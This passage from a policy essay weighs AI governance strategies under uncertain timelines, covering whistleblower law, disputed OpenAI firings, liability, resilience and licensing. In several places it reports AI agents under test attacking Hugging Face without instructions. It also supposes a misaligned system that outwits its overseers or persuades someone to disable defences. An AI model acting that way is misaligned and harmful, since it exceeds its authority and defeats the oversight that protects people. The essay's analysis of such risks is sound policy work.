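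Winter and Bullock therefore want agencies to write such definitions, because agencies can update them faster than legislatures can amend a statute. The drawback is that unelected officials gain more control over an important technology.

They also oppose a broad federal ban on state AI laws, which Congress considered in 2025 before the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop it. Congress passes so few laws that it would be unlikely to reverse such a ban or replace the state laws with federal ones. Thierer sees the state laws mainly as a burden, but on the optionality view they are second-best rules that Congress should override only after deciding what should replace them.

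### Whistleblowers and the OpenAI dismissals

A trigger cannot fire if nobody in government knows what happened. Company reports help, but managers decide what goes into them. Whistleblower protection gives officials a second source by making it illegal to punish employees who report a danger.

American law leaves large gaps in whistleblower protection. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) explains that protections for private-sector workers mostly cover reports of specific kinds of wrongdoing, usually breaches of the law. Many of the most serious AI risks are not yet illegal. California's SB 53 goes further, but only for risks of more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage, and only for employees whose job is to assess or manage such risks. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell,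 2025) blames late amendments for narrowing the group of people the law protects.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill from Senator Chuck Grassley, would protect whistleblowers who report any "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if no one has broken a law. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, with protections extended to contractors. Winter and Bullock support Grassley's bill and think it would cost companies little beyond the occasional frivolous lawsuit.

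A dispute at OpenAI shows how much such a law might leave unsettled. Around the start of October 2026, the company fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), a report from the Associated Press, OpenAI gave the reason as a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found violations of its policies on sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

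The researchers dispute OpenAI's account of the firings. Korbak says the company told him it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. He says talking to METR was his job. Balesni believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), Wang says OpenAI faulted her for opening an executive's email, although it had given her access for recruiting and had not acted on her request to remove it. OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but gave no specific reasons and did not link the dismissals to METR.

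Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, adds that OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at the research group Redwood Research. The three say they never shared confidential information outside the company.

Outsiders cannot tell who is right. The disappearing messages do not prove a leak, and the timing does not prove a motive, though it looks bad for OpenAI. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026) points out that two days earlier, the company's president had signed the September accord at the White House, which also committed AI companies to work with outside evaluators.

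Grassley's bill might not have protected the three researchers even if their account is correct. As Winter and Bullock describe it, the bill covers disclosures to an appropriate government agency, and METR and Redwood are private organisations. They would also have to show that they had reported a substantial and specific danger, and that OpenAI dismissed them for doing so. Writing about an earlier dismissal at OpenAI, Sayidali and colleagues say almost no one can prove that such a firing was retaliation. The bill would help mostly by forcing the company to defend its reasons in a formal proceeding and stopping it from sending the dispute to private arbitration.

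A secure government office for such reports would be useful on either account. If OpenAI punished legitimate safety work, employees need a legally protected way to report concerns. If the three were careless with secrets, the office would have given them a safer place to take their concerns. According to the researchers' letter, the dismissals are making current employees afraid to speak, which would reduce the information reaching governments whatever OpenAI's motive was.

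### When security hides wrongdoing

OpenAI has reason to worry about leaks. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), the dismissals followed the arrest of an OpenAI engineer for allegedly bugging an executive meeting room. Companies can protect themselves by letting fewer people see a model's weights, logging who opens which file and punishing unapproved contact with outsiders. These precautions also make it harder for an honest employee to collect evidence and show it to anyone.

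Suppose a few executives secretly train a model to favour their own political interests, and each person who can inspect the model has an independent 2% chance of noticing and reporting it. If 500 people have access, someone will almost certainly report it, but if only ten do, the chance is about 18%, and lower if the executives choose the ten. Tight security is valuable against foreign thieves, but by limiting who can inspect the model, it could make structural risk worse by helping insiders gain power unnoticed.

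Winter and Bullock warn that overly broad whistleblower laws could help employees take trade secrets. The solution is probably to write an exception for whistleblowers into the security standard, so that any employee may take evidence to a designated office whose staff are cleared to see it. Employees of American intelligence agencies can similarly bring classified complaints to an inspector general.

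### Liability and insurance

Lawsuits can encourage caution without anyone having to predict the danger, because a company that must pay for harm has a reason to prevent it. Winter and Bullock want legislatures to reform liability law to do this. Liability works best for harms the company can afford to pay for. A company with $50 billion in assets and a 1% chance of causing $10 billion in damage expects to pay $100 million, which is the full expected cost. If the damage would be $1 trillion, the expected cost to society is $10 billion, but the company expects to pay only $500 million. In the most extreme case, it is too late to sue, as the host says in AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024). Trout (2024) notes that even governments could not cover losses on that scale. Weil (2026), in *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, favours compulsory liability insurance,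 so that insurers would risk their own capital when they judge a developer's safety. But insurers have little data on AI accidents, and EconoFact cites a 2025 report that OpenAI could not buy as much cover as it might need. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, and even then insurers priced the risk without making their customers reduce it. Insurance is therefore more promising if timelines are long.

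### Abuse, inaction and disputed triggers

Critics of Winter and Bullock's strategy worry that a government with new powers will find excuses to use them. Bullock admits he cannot rule this out. He and Winter reply that most of their list is expertise and information, which are hard to turn against citizens, and that Congress and the White House can supervise the agencies.

White House supervision offers little protection if the White House itself abuses its power. Winter and Bullock leave wider emergency powers off their list because, they say, the US government appears to have abused such powers to punish Anthropic for its position in a contract negotiation with the Department of War. They also suggest barring officials from using AI systems that would carry out illegal orders. These precautions are a good defence of hiring and reporting, but a weaker one of dormant licensing, which gives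 officials power over companies. An abusive government could deliberately declare a false alarm, and in the example a false alarm one time in five is enough to cancel the benefit in the long world.

Information can also be useless if nobody wants to act on it. Months before the Hugging Face attack, two OpenAI employees warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move fast so the models could ship on time, according to a letter from 20 House Democrats that Constantin describes. Governments can be just as slow to act. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *This Is What Should Unite the Right and the Left on A.I* (2026), people who guided AI policy under presidents of different parties complain that Washington lacks urgency.

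Bullock answers that rapid progress may produce a surge of public demand for regulation, and that even the companies might then prefer a government able to regulate competently. That is plausible, but the demand might come only after the damage. A conditional law is a better answer because legislators commit in advance, but they still have to be willing to pass it when the danger looks less urgent.

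People may also disagree about whether a trigger has been met, and Bullock concedes that not everyone will agree on when AI has become dangerous enough to regulate. If a law had named "an AI agent attacks an outside computer system without instructions" as its trigger, the July attack would seem to qualify, but OpenAI could have blamed a badly designed test and argued that the model itself was safe to use. It might also have kept the attack quiet. Koch notes that OpenAI disclosed it only after Hugging Face had announced it, and didn't disclose at least one other incident for weeks, until outside investigators found it.

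Legislators can settle part of this in advance by naming an independent body to decide whether the event has occurred and letting the stricter rules start automatically unless Congress votes to stop them. They must also choose how sensitive the trigger should be. Suppose a broader definition caught three-quarters of the dangerous cases in time instead of half, but also caused a false alarm in one long world out of ten. The scores in the two short worlds would rise from 6 to 7.5 and from 3 to 3.5, while the score in the long world would fall from 1 to 0.5. If the two short worlds are equally likely, the broader trigger has the higher expected value as long as the probability of the long world is below two-thirds.

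## The case for making society harder to harm

A policy trigger that activates late matters less if society can withstand the harm in the meantime. Resilience is society's ability to prevent, absorb and recover from harm, whatever its source. A hospital with its own generators can keep treating patients whether a hacker, a faulty AI agent or a storm cuts off the power.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton University, put resilience at the centre of AI policy in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI to earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity, and expect it to spread slowly because organisations take a long time to change how they work. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call advanced AI transformative and expect its abilities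 to keep improving quickly. They still think people and organisations will set the pace of change, and they call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. The neglect may be ending. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, has committed $25 billion to "societal resilience in the age of AI", according to Woollaston (2026), in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?*

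### Why resilience needs no forecast

Narayanan and Kapoor do not think anyone can usefully estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe, and they note that existing estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. They therefore want policies that "remain helpful, or at least not harmful" if the assumptions behind them are wrong, which is almost exactly the "never harmful" test. They sort resilience measures into four groups.

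| Group | Examples | If AI becomes superintelligent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Protecting the foundations of democracy | A free press, fair labour markets | Still helps |
| Building knowledge and skills | Research on AI risks, transparency rules, technical experts in government | Still helps |
| Direct defences | Early warning systems, incentives for defenders to adopt AI, whistleblower protection | Still helps |
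| Spreading AI and control over it | Competition, open models, several regulators instead of one | Might make AI harder to control |

Narayanan and Kapoor call the first three groups "no regret" policies. They also recommend the fourth, cautiously and for now, as long as governments get better at changing course. That recommendation makes sense only if superintelligence is unlikely to arrive soon, so a government that cannot rule out a short timeline should be much less confident about the fourth group.

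Policymakers can invest in resilience without agreeing on when transformative AI will arrive, but even the first three groups require some judgement about which threats are most likely. For example, a health ministry with money for either a vaccine stockpile or better hospital cybersecurity has to decide which to buy first.

The value of resilience also varies between scenarios, though it is rarely negative. In the RAND paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) borrows the sociologist Charles Perrow's idea of "normal accidents", which holds that some accidents are inevitable in complicated and tightly linked systems because small failures combine in ways nobody can foresee. Jackson argues that resilience matters more as AI incidents become more severe and spread more easily.

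He also thinks a country that adopts AI late but handles accidents well could overtake one that adopted it first. Suppose the first country gains 100 units a year from AI and loses 40 to accidents, while the second starts three years later, gains the same and loses only 20. The second country's total net gain catches up in year twelve. This is a good reason to invest in resilience if the competition lasts for decades, but it will not persuade a government that expects the leader to gain a decisive advantage within five years.

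### Why limiting access might make things worse

Narayanan and Kapoor contrast resilience with nonproliferation, which means limiting how many people can obtain powerful AI, for instance through licences or bans on open-weight models. They object that nonproliferation makes society depend on a single barrier. If somebody steals a model's weights or finds a cheap way to train an equivalent, that barrier fails all at once, and hospitals and utilities that relied on it have no defences of their own.

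Falling costs make this more likely. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) reports that training OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020, and that two years later another company claimed to match its performance for a tenth of the price.

Limits on access also leave fewer companies building models, so more products depend on the same models. A flaw in one model then exposes every product that uses it, much as computer worms in the 2000s spread through the many machines running Microsoft Windows. Outside researchers lose the deep access they need to study safety, and the remaining companies gain market power, which adds to structural risk.

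*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), a follow-up essay by Kapoor and Narayanan, adds that governments would have to keep tightening the limits. Nuclear weapons depend on enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain, but AI has no equivalent bottleneck, and rivals can match the best models within months. The essay cites the example of encryption software, whose export the US government once restricted, criminally investigating a programmer who had released some. Courts and later officials rolled the restrictions back, and encryption went on to make online banking and shopping possible.

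These are good arguments against making access limits the main defence, but they are weaker against a short delay while hospitals and utilities fix their software. Kapoor and Narayanan partly accept this, saying that restrictions might help in the short run and that testing before release could give defenders more time.

### Avoid, defend and remedy

Bernardi and colleagues offer a way to find measures that work even after a dangerous capability has spread. They divide harm into three stages: someone uses AI dangerously, this leads to a first harmful event, and that event has wider effects. Avoidance measures make the dangerous use harder or less attractive, defence measures make it less likely to succeed, and remedy measures limit the damage if it does.

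The power grid measures below come from Bernardi and colleagues. The pathogen measures apply the same scheme to safeguards listed by Kapoor and Narayanan and by Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues in *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025).

| | Cyberattack on a power grid | Attack with a pathogen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Avoid | International agreements to prosecute attackers, better detection of intruders | Checks on orders for synthetic DNA, tracking of dangerous materials |
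| Defend | AI that finds and patches flaws, networks for sharing warnings | Shared threat warnings, protective equipment, protection for crowded buildings |
| Remedy | Backup power for hospitals, rehearsed restarts, compensation | Stockpiled drugs and vaccines, trained medics, emergency plans |

Suppose terrorists would otherwise attempt 100 attacks on a power grid. Avoidance stops half of them, so 50 go ahead. Defence stops 80% of those, so ten succeed. If backup power and a quick restart halve the damage from each, the total damage equals that of five full attacks. Together, the three layers prevent 95% of the damage, although none would prevent more than 80% alone.

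Layered defenses work only if the layers fail separately. Otherwise, an attacker who steals one administrator's password might be able to switch off the intrusion alarm, block patches and disable the backup system.

In the biological case, an attacker might ask an AI model how to modify a virus and then order the DNA. A supplier that screens its orders could refuse this one, but screening is the least dependable layer of defense because the attacker needs only one supplier anywhere in the world that doesn't do it. Even with the DNA, the attacker still needs laboratory equipment and practical skill. If these barriers fail and people become infected, speed matters most. When cases double every week, a monitoring system that detects the outbreak three weeks earlier lets the response begin with one-eighth as many cases. The same system would help in a natural pandemic or after a laboratory accident.

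Rich countries still have a lot to do to become more resilient. Gandhi and colleagues applied their indicators to Australia and found room for improvement in medical stockpiles, the screening of chemical and biological purchases, and cybersecurity across government. They could not say whether Australia was resilient enough, because nobody has defined a sufficient level.

A guide for policymakers supported by Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, similarly recommends that governments reduce vulnerabilities, limit the spread of harm and preserve their ability to adapt (Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé, 2026, *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*). Limiting the spread might mean keeping a hospital's medical devices on a separate network from its email. Preserving the ability to adapt is close to Winter and Bullock's idea of optionality.

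Meanwhile, defences have to improve just to keep the risk from rising, because there is more to protect every year. Régis and colleagues cite OECD figures showing that the share of firms using AI rose from 8.7% in 2023 to 20.2% in 2025. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) warns that operators of American critical infrastructure are adopting AI faster than anyone can make it safe. Jackson cites a survey of companies already using AI in which only one in five said they had a mature system for governing autonomous agents.

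### Evidence from 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic held back Mythos from general release because it considered the model too good at hacking. Through Project Glasswing, it let selected organisations use the model to find and fix flaws in important software. The participants included JPMorgan Chase, Apple and Microsoft, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *No to laissez faire on AI yes to a light touch*. Glasswing limited access in order to increase resilience, so it does not fall clearly on either side of Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction.

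It is less clear how much this helped. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI, found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. Defenders have to find a flaw before they can fix it, so the model may have been more useful to attackers than to defenders. If the trend continued, other models would catch up after about seven months. A large bank can fix a lot of software in that time, but a small hospital outside the programme probably cannot. Kapoor and Narayanan call Glasswing important, but insufficient for this reason, and want similar help for schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies.

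The next big test came in October, after security researchers using OpenAI and Google models found two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs an estimated 70% of websites. PHP's developers shipped emergency fixes on 21 October (The Next Web, *PHP rushes out emergency patches*, 2026). Word had leaked early, and many people feared that attackers with AI would act before website owners could install the fixes. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026). Five days after the release, attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, but there were no reports of mass attacks, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026).

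The episode is encouraging, because defenders with AI found the flaws and the organisations most at risk had a fallback. But five quiet days are not much evidence, and nobody knows what would have happened without the emergency closures. The episode also complicates the argument about single points of failure, because most of the web came to depend on PHP, which is free and open software, without any government restricting the alternatives.

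In November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents. According to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026), the attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. The centre said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not new in kind. It also said good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen.

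This is the best evidence for resilience so far. Ordinary precautions such as installing updates promptly and using strong passwords seem to work against AI-assisted attackers, and the resale of access suggests that people can get around AI companies' controls. But security experts have recommended these precautions for years, and the victims had not taken them. The centre could also count only the attacks it knew about, and the most sophisticated attackers are the hardest to detect.

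### When defences come too late

Some defences are quick to put in place, but many take years. Bernardi and colleagues point out that societies took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely understood. Suppose a programme secures a tenth of a country's hospitals each year. If much more capable attackers appear after two years, 80% of hospitals are still exposed. The programme would already prevent about a fifth of the harm from random accidents, but it might prevent almost none of the harm from attackers who look for the weakest target, because they can choose an unprotected hospital.

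If timelines are short, the best defences to start with are those that work within months, such as software fixes, DNA screening by the largest suppliers and rehearsals for blackouts. New hospitals and grid equipment are better investments if timelines are long.

Politics further slows efforts to build resilience. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that these efforts require legislation, funding and cooperation between many agencies, and the US federal government has a poor reputation for all three. A president can restrict AI companies with one order, which is partly why restrictions are tempting. Kapoor and Narayanan would rather fix ordinary policymaking, which is a sensible goal for the next twenty years but one that governments are unlikely to achieve in three.

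Tools for defenders can also help attackers. Kapoor and Narayanan respond with the example of fuzzers, programs that feed software unusual inputs until something breaks. Anyone could download fuzzers, but they mostly helped defenders, who know their own systems better and can fix the flaws they find. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that teenagers managed to knock major websites offline in the early days of the internet.

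Giving defenders early access to AI tools helps only if the resulting fixes reach users before attackers can exploit the flaws. If defenders get a powerful AI tool four months before attackers, but a hospital takes nine months to install the fixes, the hospital is exposed for five months, and attackers can use the published fixes to find the flaws. The problem is worse in biology, because a new vaccine needs trials, factories and people willing to take it, whereas software companies can send a fix to millions of computers overnight.

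### The objection from AI 2027

In mid-2025, the AI Futures Project, best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI rapidly improves itself and becomes superintelligent, published a rebuttal to Narayanan and Kapoor. The rebuttal, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, argues that the boldest users, rather than the most cautious, determine how fast AI spreads. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their hospitals to adopt it. The group worries most about adoption by AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies face little regulation and already use their own models for research, so the group expects AI to begin improving itself within two to ten years and to become far more capable than Narayanan and Kapoor think possible.

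If they are right, the layers of defence could fail together. Patches, audits and intrusion alarms depend on defenders roughly keeping up with the attacker. A misaligned system that was better than its overseers at hacking, planning and persuasion might find a way through every layer, or convince somebody to switch the defences off.

Events since then have partly supported the critics. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2025 that an AI system would have to prove reliable in minor tasks before anyone trusted it with important ones. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were still being tested at the time. METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic also suggests that AI companies are not waiting for the rest of the economy.

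Kapoor and Narayanan, from the resilience camp, reply that their argument about misuse never depended on slow adoption, because an attacker does not have to reorganise a company before using AI. On self-improvement, Kapoor and colleagues see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. They had frontier agents write research papers, and expert reviewers rejected the papers. They still take self-improvement seriously and plan to repeat the test regularly with better models. The two camps have also published a joint essay on where they agree.

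Narayanan and Kapoor expect better AI to help overseers detect deception as well as help models deceive, since overseers can examine a model's internal workings and the model cannot easily examine theirs. That advantage is real, but it depends on how well researchers can interpret what they find and on whether the AI systems helping them are trustworthy.

Suppose that, on the invented scale from the first section, resilience scores 1 in the short misalignment world, 2 in the short misuse world and 3 in the long one. It never does harm, but its largest regret is 8, because strict licensing scores 9 in the misalignment world. But a government can combine resilience with any other rule. If the effects simply add up, reporting with resilience scores 4 in all three worlds, and licensing with resilience scores 10, 6 and −1. The largest regrets of the two combinations are still 6 and 5, the same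 as for reporting and licensing alone. Resilience improves the outcome in every world, but the government still has to choose between the two rules.

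## The case for planning around short timelines

In the invented example, licensing scores 6 points higher than reporting if AI arrives soon and is misaligned, and 5 points lower if the timeline is long and the danger is structural. People who plan around short timelines would choose licensing and accept the lower score if the timeline is long, because they think the choice matters more if AI arrives soon. They reason that a country with twenty years to spare can repeal a bad AI law, but a country that loses control of its AI systems in 2029 may never regain it.

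### Clark's "regretful" actions

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, described the dilemma in a March 2025 issue of his newsletter, *What if the timelines are correct?* He had been recommending policies that help whether powerful AI arrives in 2030, 2035 or 2040: building up independent organisations that test models, monitoring AI's effects on the economy, investing in chip factories and electricity, and improving security at frontier developers. Like Ball, he called these "no regret" actions. He then asked whether they would be enough if powerful AI arrived in late 2026 or 2027, and answered "almost certainly not".

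Clark listed three stronger actions that would help on a short timeline but that people would probably regret on a long one.

| Action | Benefit if the timeline is short | Cost if it is long |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Extreme security at AI companies | Spies and insiders find it harder to steal models | Work becomes slow and unpleasant, and companies may later abandon the precautions |
| Compulsory testing by outsiders before release | Testers can find dangers before the public gets the model | Development slows, and the rule may provoke a backlash like the one against SB 1047 |
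| Publicising specific misuses of AI | Policymakers take the danger seriously | If nothing happens, people ignore later warnings |

He worried about making such bets and did not recommend them outright. Security is on both of his lists, so a policy can be "no regret" at one strength and a bet at another. His idea of regret, like Ball's, leaves out the harm of doing too little if the timeline is short.

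### Amodei's case for binding rules

By June 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was publicly calling for compulsory testing, one of Clark's three actions. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), he writes that safety advocates, including Anthropic, had focused on keeping options open through transparency laws, export controls on chips, and data on AI's effects on jobs. He says these measures had felt like all that was possible but "are not enough."

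He thinks AI could amount to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" if current trends last another year or two, while Congress can take several years to act. He also thinks the dangers are now specific enough to write rules for, which they were not in 2024. His main example is the hacking ability of Mythos, and he believes biological risks may soon follow.

Amodei wants governments to treat frontier models roughly as they treat aircraft:

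- Qualified outsiders would test the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could worsen the other three.
- The government could block a model's release because of those dangers, but not for other reasons, and the law would guard against political favouritism.
- Developers would have to meet strong security standards and report serious incidents promptly.

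Outside safety regulation, he proposes wage insurance and other support for workers, and tighter controls on exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment.

Such rules could hold back Anthropic's smaller rivals, but the company's *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026) would exempt any developer that earns $500 million or less a year from AI and spends $1 billion or less on AI research. The framework also suggests an agency might have to go to court before restricting a model.

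Amodei wants governments to make rules for the dangers that are visible now and to respond faster to the next ones, rather than base all policy on a forecast. In Winter and Bullock's terms, he thinks the trigger for binding rules has already occurred. He accepts that governments may soon need harsher measures, of the kind they use for nuclear materials, but warns against getting "ahead of ourselves".

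Legislation may come too late. If Congress takes three years to pass a law and the "country of geniuses" takes two to arrive, the law will be a year late, and Anthropic's framework would give developers another six months to engage an independent evaluator. Amodei hopes that public alarm will make legislators move faster than usual. So far the White House has acted fastest, improvising restrictions on Anthropic's models in June. *The path for federal frontier AI governance*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), says the administration also asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 temporarily, and calls the result a de facto licensing scheme. The executive branch can act within a short timeline, but here it acted without the legal protections Amodei wants.

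### Where effort might count for more

The usual argument for betting on short timelines is that effort achieves more if timelines are short. If AI transforms society by 2029, few people will have had time to work on the problem, so each person's work will matter more. They also know more about the world they are planning for, because it will probably have the same leading companies as today and similar models. People who think a catastrophe is unlikely overall may also think that most of the danger comes from AI arriving unusually early.

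It is also easier to switch from short-timeline plans to long-timeline plans than the reverse. If nothing dramatic has happened by 2031, people who prepared for a short timeline can turn to slower projects, but people who wrongly prepared for a long one may not get another chance. Staff and money can be redirected in this way, but laws are much harder to change unless they have sunset clauses.

On the other side, some work has to be done in order. Negotiators need years to build the trust behind some treaties, and a new research field has to train its first students before they can train others. Extra money in the final year can't replace those earlier steps. Politics may also be more favourable later if the current government is unwilling to regulate, although the American interventions in June weaken that argument. US federal policy could matter on almost any timeline, while medium-sized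 countries probably have more influence on longer ones.

People who are very pessimistic about short timelines have another reason to work on long ones. Suppose a policy multiplies the odds of avoiding catastrophe by 1.5. That would raise a 50% chance of avoiding it to 60%, but a 5% chance to only about 7%. The increase is more than four times as large when the chance starts at 50%, which could cancel most of the advantage of working on short timelines.

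### How small changes reverse the answer

The philosopher Toby Ord, in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five. For simplicity, this example counts every later date as a long timeline. A hypothetical government can adopt only one of two policies. The first has an effect of 5 if the timeline is short, the second has an effect of 1 if it is long, and neither does anything otherwise. The expected value is 0.2 × 5 = 1.0 for the first policy and 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for the second, so the government should choose the first, even though it has an 80% chance of having no effect.

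Any one of several small changes reverses the result.

| Assumption | Short-timeline policy | Long-timeline policy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original figures | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| The chance of a short timeline is 15% | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| The effect on a short timeline is 3.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| The short-timeline policy comes too late one time in four | 0.75 | 0.8 |
| The short-timeline policy does harm of 0.3 if the timeline is long | 0.76 | 0.8 |

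The two policies have equal expected effects when the chance of a short timeline is one in six, or about 17%. Nobody can forecast AI precisely enough to tell a 17% chance from a 20% chance. The effect of 5 is even less certain, because there is no record of how such policies perform while AI is transforming the world.

The answer is much more stable for people who expect AI soon. At a 50% chance of a short timeline, the first policy scores 2.5 and the second 0.5, and the first would still score higher if its effect fell from 5 to 2. Daniel Kokotajlo, *AI 2027*'s lead author, is roughly in this position. According to Ord, Kokotajlo's median date for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks is 2030. His timeline is nearly enough to decide between the policies, whereas the choice for people near Ord's estimate depends on policy details that nobody knows.

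### Arguing from the worst case

Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, argues for early regulation without relying on a timeline or an exact probability of catastrophe. His Lawfare essay, *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (Tokson 2024), replies to Narayanan and Kapoor, who think estimates of extinction risk are too unreliable to guide policy. Tokson points out that governments have acted on climate change, pandemics and genetic modification without precise figures. When a new technology carries a real but incalculable risk of catastrophe, he would use maximin, which means choosing the policy with the best worst case. For AI, he thinks that means meaningful regulation now.

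Tokson also thinks experts can roughly estimate the risk of extinction by splitting it into parts that have some precedent: that AI surpasses human abilities, that developers fail to align it, and that a more capable species wipes out a weaker one. If the chances are 50%, 40% and 50%, multiplying them gives a 10% risk. If each chance is half as large, the risk is just over 1%. The estimate is very uncertain, but even the lower figure would justify a great deal of effort to prevent extinction.

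That is a good argument for regulation, but it isn't a maximin argument. A rule that cuts the risk of extinction from 10% to 1% leaves the worst case as bad as before, so under strict maximin the rule is no better than doing nothing. The rule is attractive because it makes the worst case less likely, which matters only to someone willing to use probabilities, however rough.

Maximin also gives no clear advice when precaution could cause a catastrophe. Tokson accepts that regulation would be unjustified if it prevented more good than harm. Marsh's *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, a guest post for the AI Futures Project, gives several examples of precautions that could bring about the disasters they are meant to prevent. Very secure data centres would greatly reduce the theft of models, but they might hide a company's progress and let AI improve itself in secret. Preparing to sabotage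 Chinese data centres might help the United States keep its lead, or it might provoke a preventive attack and then a war. A government-run "Manhattan Project" could end the race between American companies but give a few officials far too much power.

### What the authors of *AI 2027* recommend

Most of the AI Futures Project's staff tentatively share Marsh's views, so even people who expect AI soon are unsure whether some of the boldest policies would help. In 2025, the group told readers of *What you can do about AI 2027* to act with "urgency but not certainty" and not to pursue extreme uncooperative actions. Marsh was confident about only two priorities. The first was for the US government to hire experts and create a joint congressional committee on AGI. The second was for it to prepare for a deal with China, which would include a register of AI chips, as well as equipment that lets a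 data centre run existing models but not train new ones.

In November 2025, three people who wrote *AI 2027* found they agreed with Narayanan and Kapoor about much of this. Their joint article in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, calls many actions sensible "in any possible future world". Both groups support transparency rules, independent audits, whistleblower protection and more technical expertise in government, and they want governments to watch for an intelligence explosion inside a secretive company. Since the two groups disagree about nearly everything beyond the next few years, this is strong evidence that the case for such policies doesn't depend on a forecast. Their agreement doesn't answer Clark's question about whether these policies are enough.

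The AI Futures Project gave its own answer in July 2026 with *AI 2040*, in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group calls this "Plan A" and presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the plan would slow research, make AI companies more transparent and spread power among more companies and countries.

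Kokotajlo doesn't think the plan is likely or safe. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), he puts the risk of total catastrophe at about 15% even if governments adopt it, and the authors give something like it a 5–20% chance of happening. He supports it because he thinks AI systems would more likely than not turn against people under current conditions. Reducing the risk from more than 50% to 15% would be a large improvement, but again only to someone who reasons with probabilities.

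The plan could also make things worse. If the deal collapsed after several years, the parties might have ten or even a hundred times as much computing power as when they signed it, and the race would resume at a much faster pace. Kokotajlo proposes that in that case they destroy the data centres built since the deal, but a government that had just decided to race seems unlikely to destroy its own.

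### Ord's case for broad timelines

Ord recommends "broad timelines", which spread the probability over many years, because informed experts disagree so widely. He thinks the debate between short and long timelines is the wrong one for most people. His own median for transformative AI is 2038, and his 80% range is 3 to 100 years. Even Kokotajlo's forecast is broad. By Ord's account, it gives a 28% chance that AI matches top experts during the current presidential term, 35% for the next term, and 37% for some later date.

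Ord thinks uncertainty doesn't justify delay, just as a mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year can't simply plan for the other 80%. He wants governments to hedge more against early transformative AI, because they would be least prepared for it. But he worries that people who already work on AI safety may have gone beyond hedging and started betting on an early date.

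The chance of short timelines reduces the value of slow projects less than some people might expect. A book takes about five years to have a real impact, so a one-in-five chance of transformative AI within five years removes only about a fifth of its expected value. Policies designed for short timelines can also do harm if transformative AI arrives later. Ord says the White House officials who drafted the export controls on chips knew that China might respond by building its own chip industry, but were focused on shorter timelines. By 2035, China will have had 13 years to build that industry, and the controls may have helped it get ahead.

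He therefore wants people to think about their work as a community, with some preparing for early dates and others for late ones. Splitting the effort is sensible because the first million dollars spent on a policy usually does more good than the tenth. The worked example assumed that the government could afford only one policy, so a small change in the forecast moved the entire budget. Suppose instead that it can fund both, and that quadrupling the money spent on either policy only doubles its effect. With a 20% chance of a short timeline, the best plan then spends about 61% of the budget on the short-timeline policy. If the chance falls to 15%, that share falls to about 44%. A small error in the forecast therefore misdirects only part of the budget.

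### Must every policy be robust?

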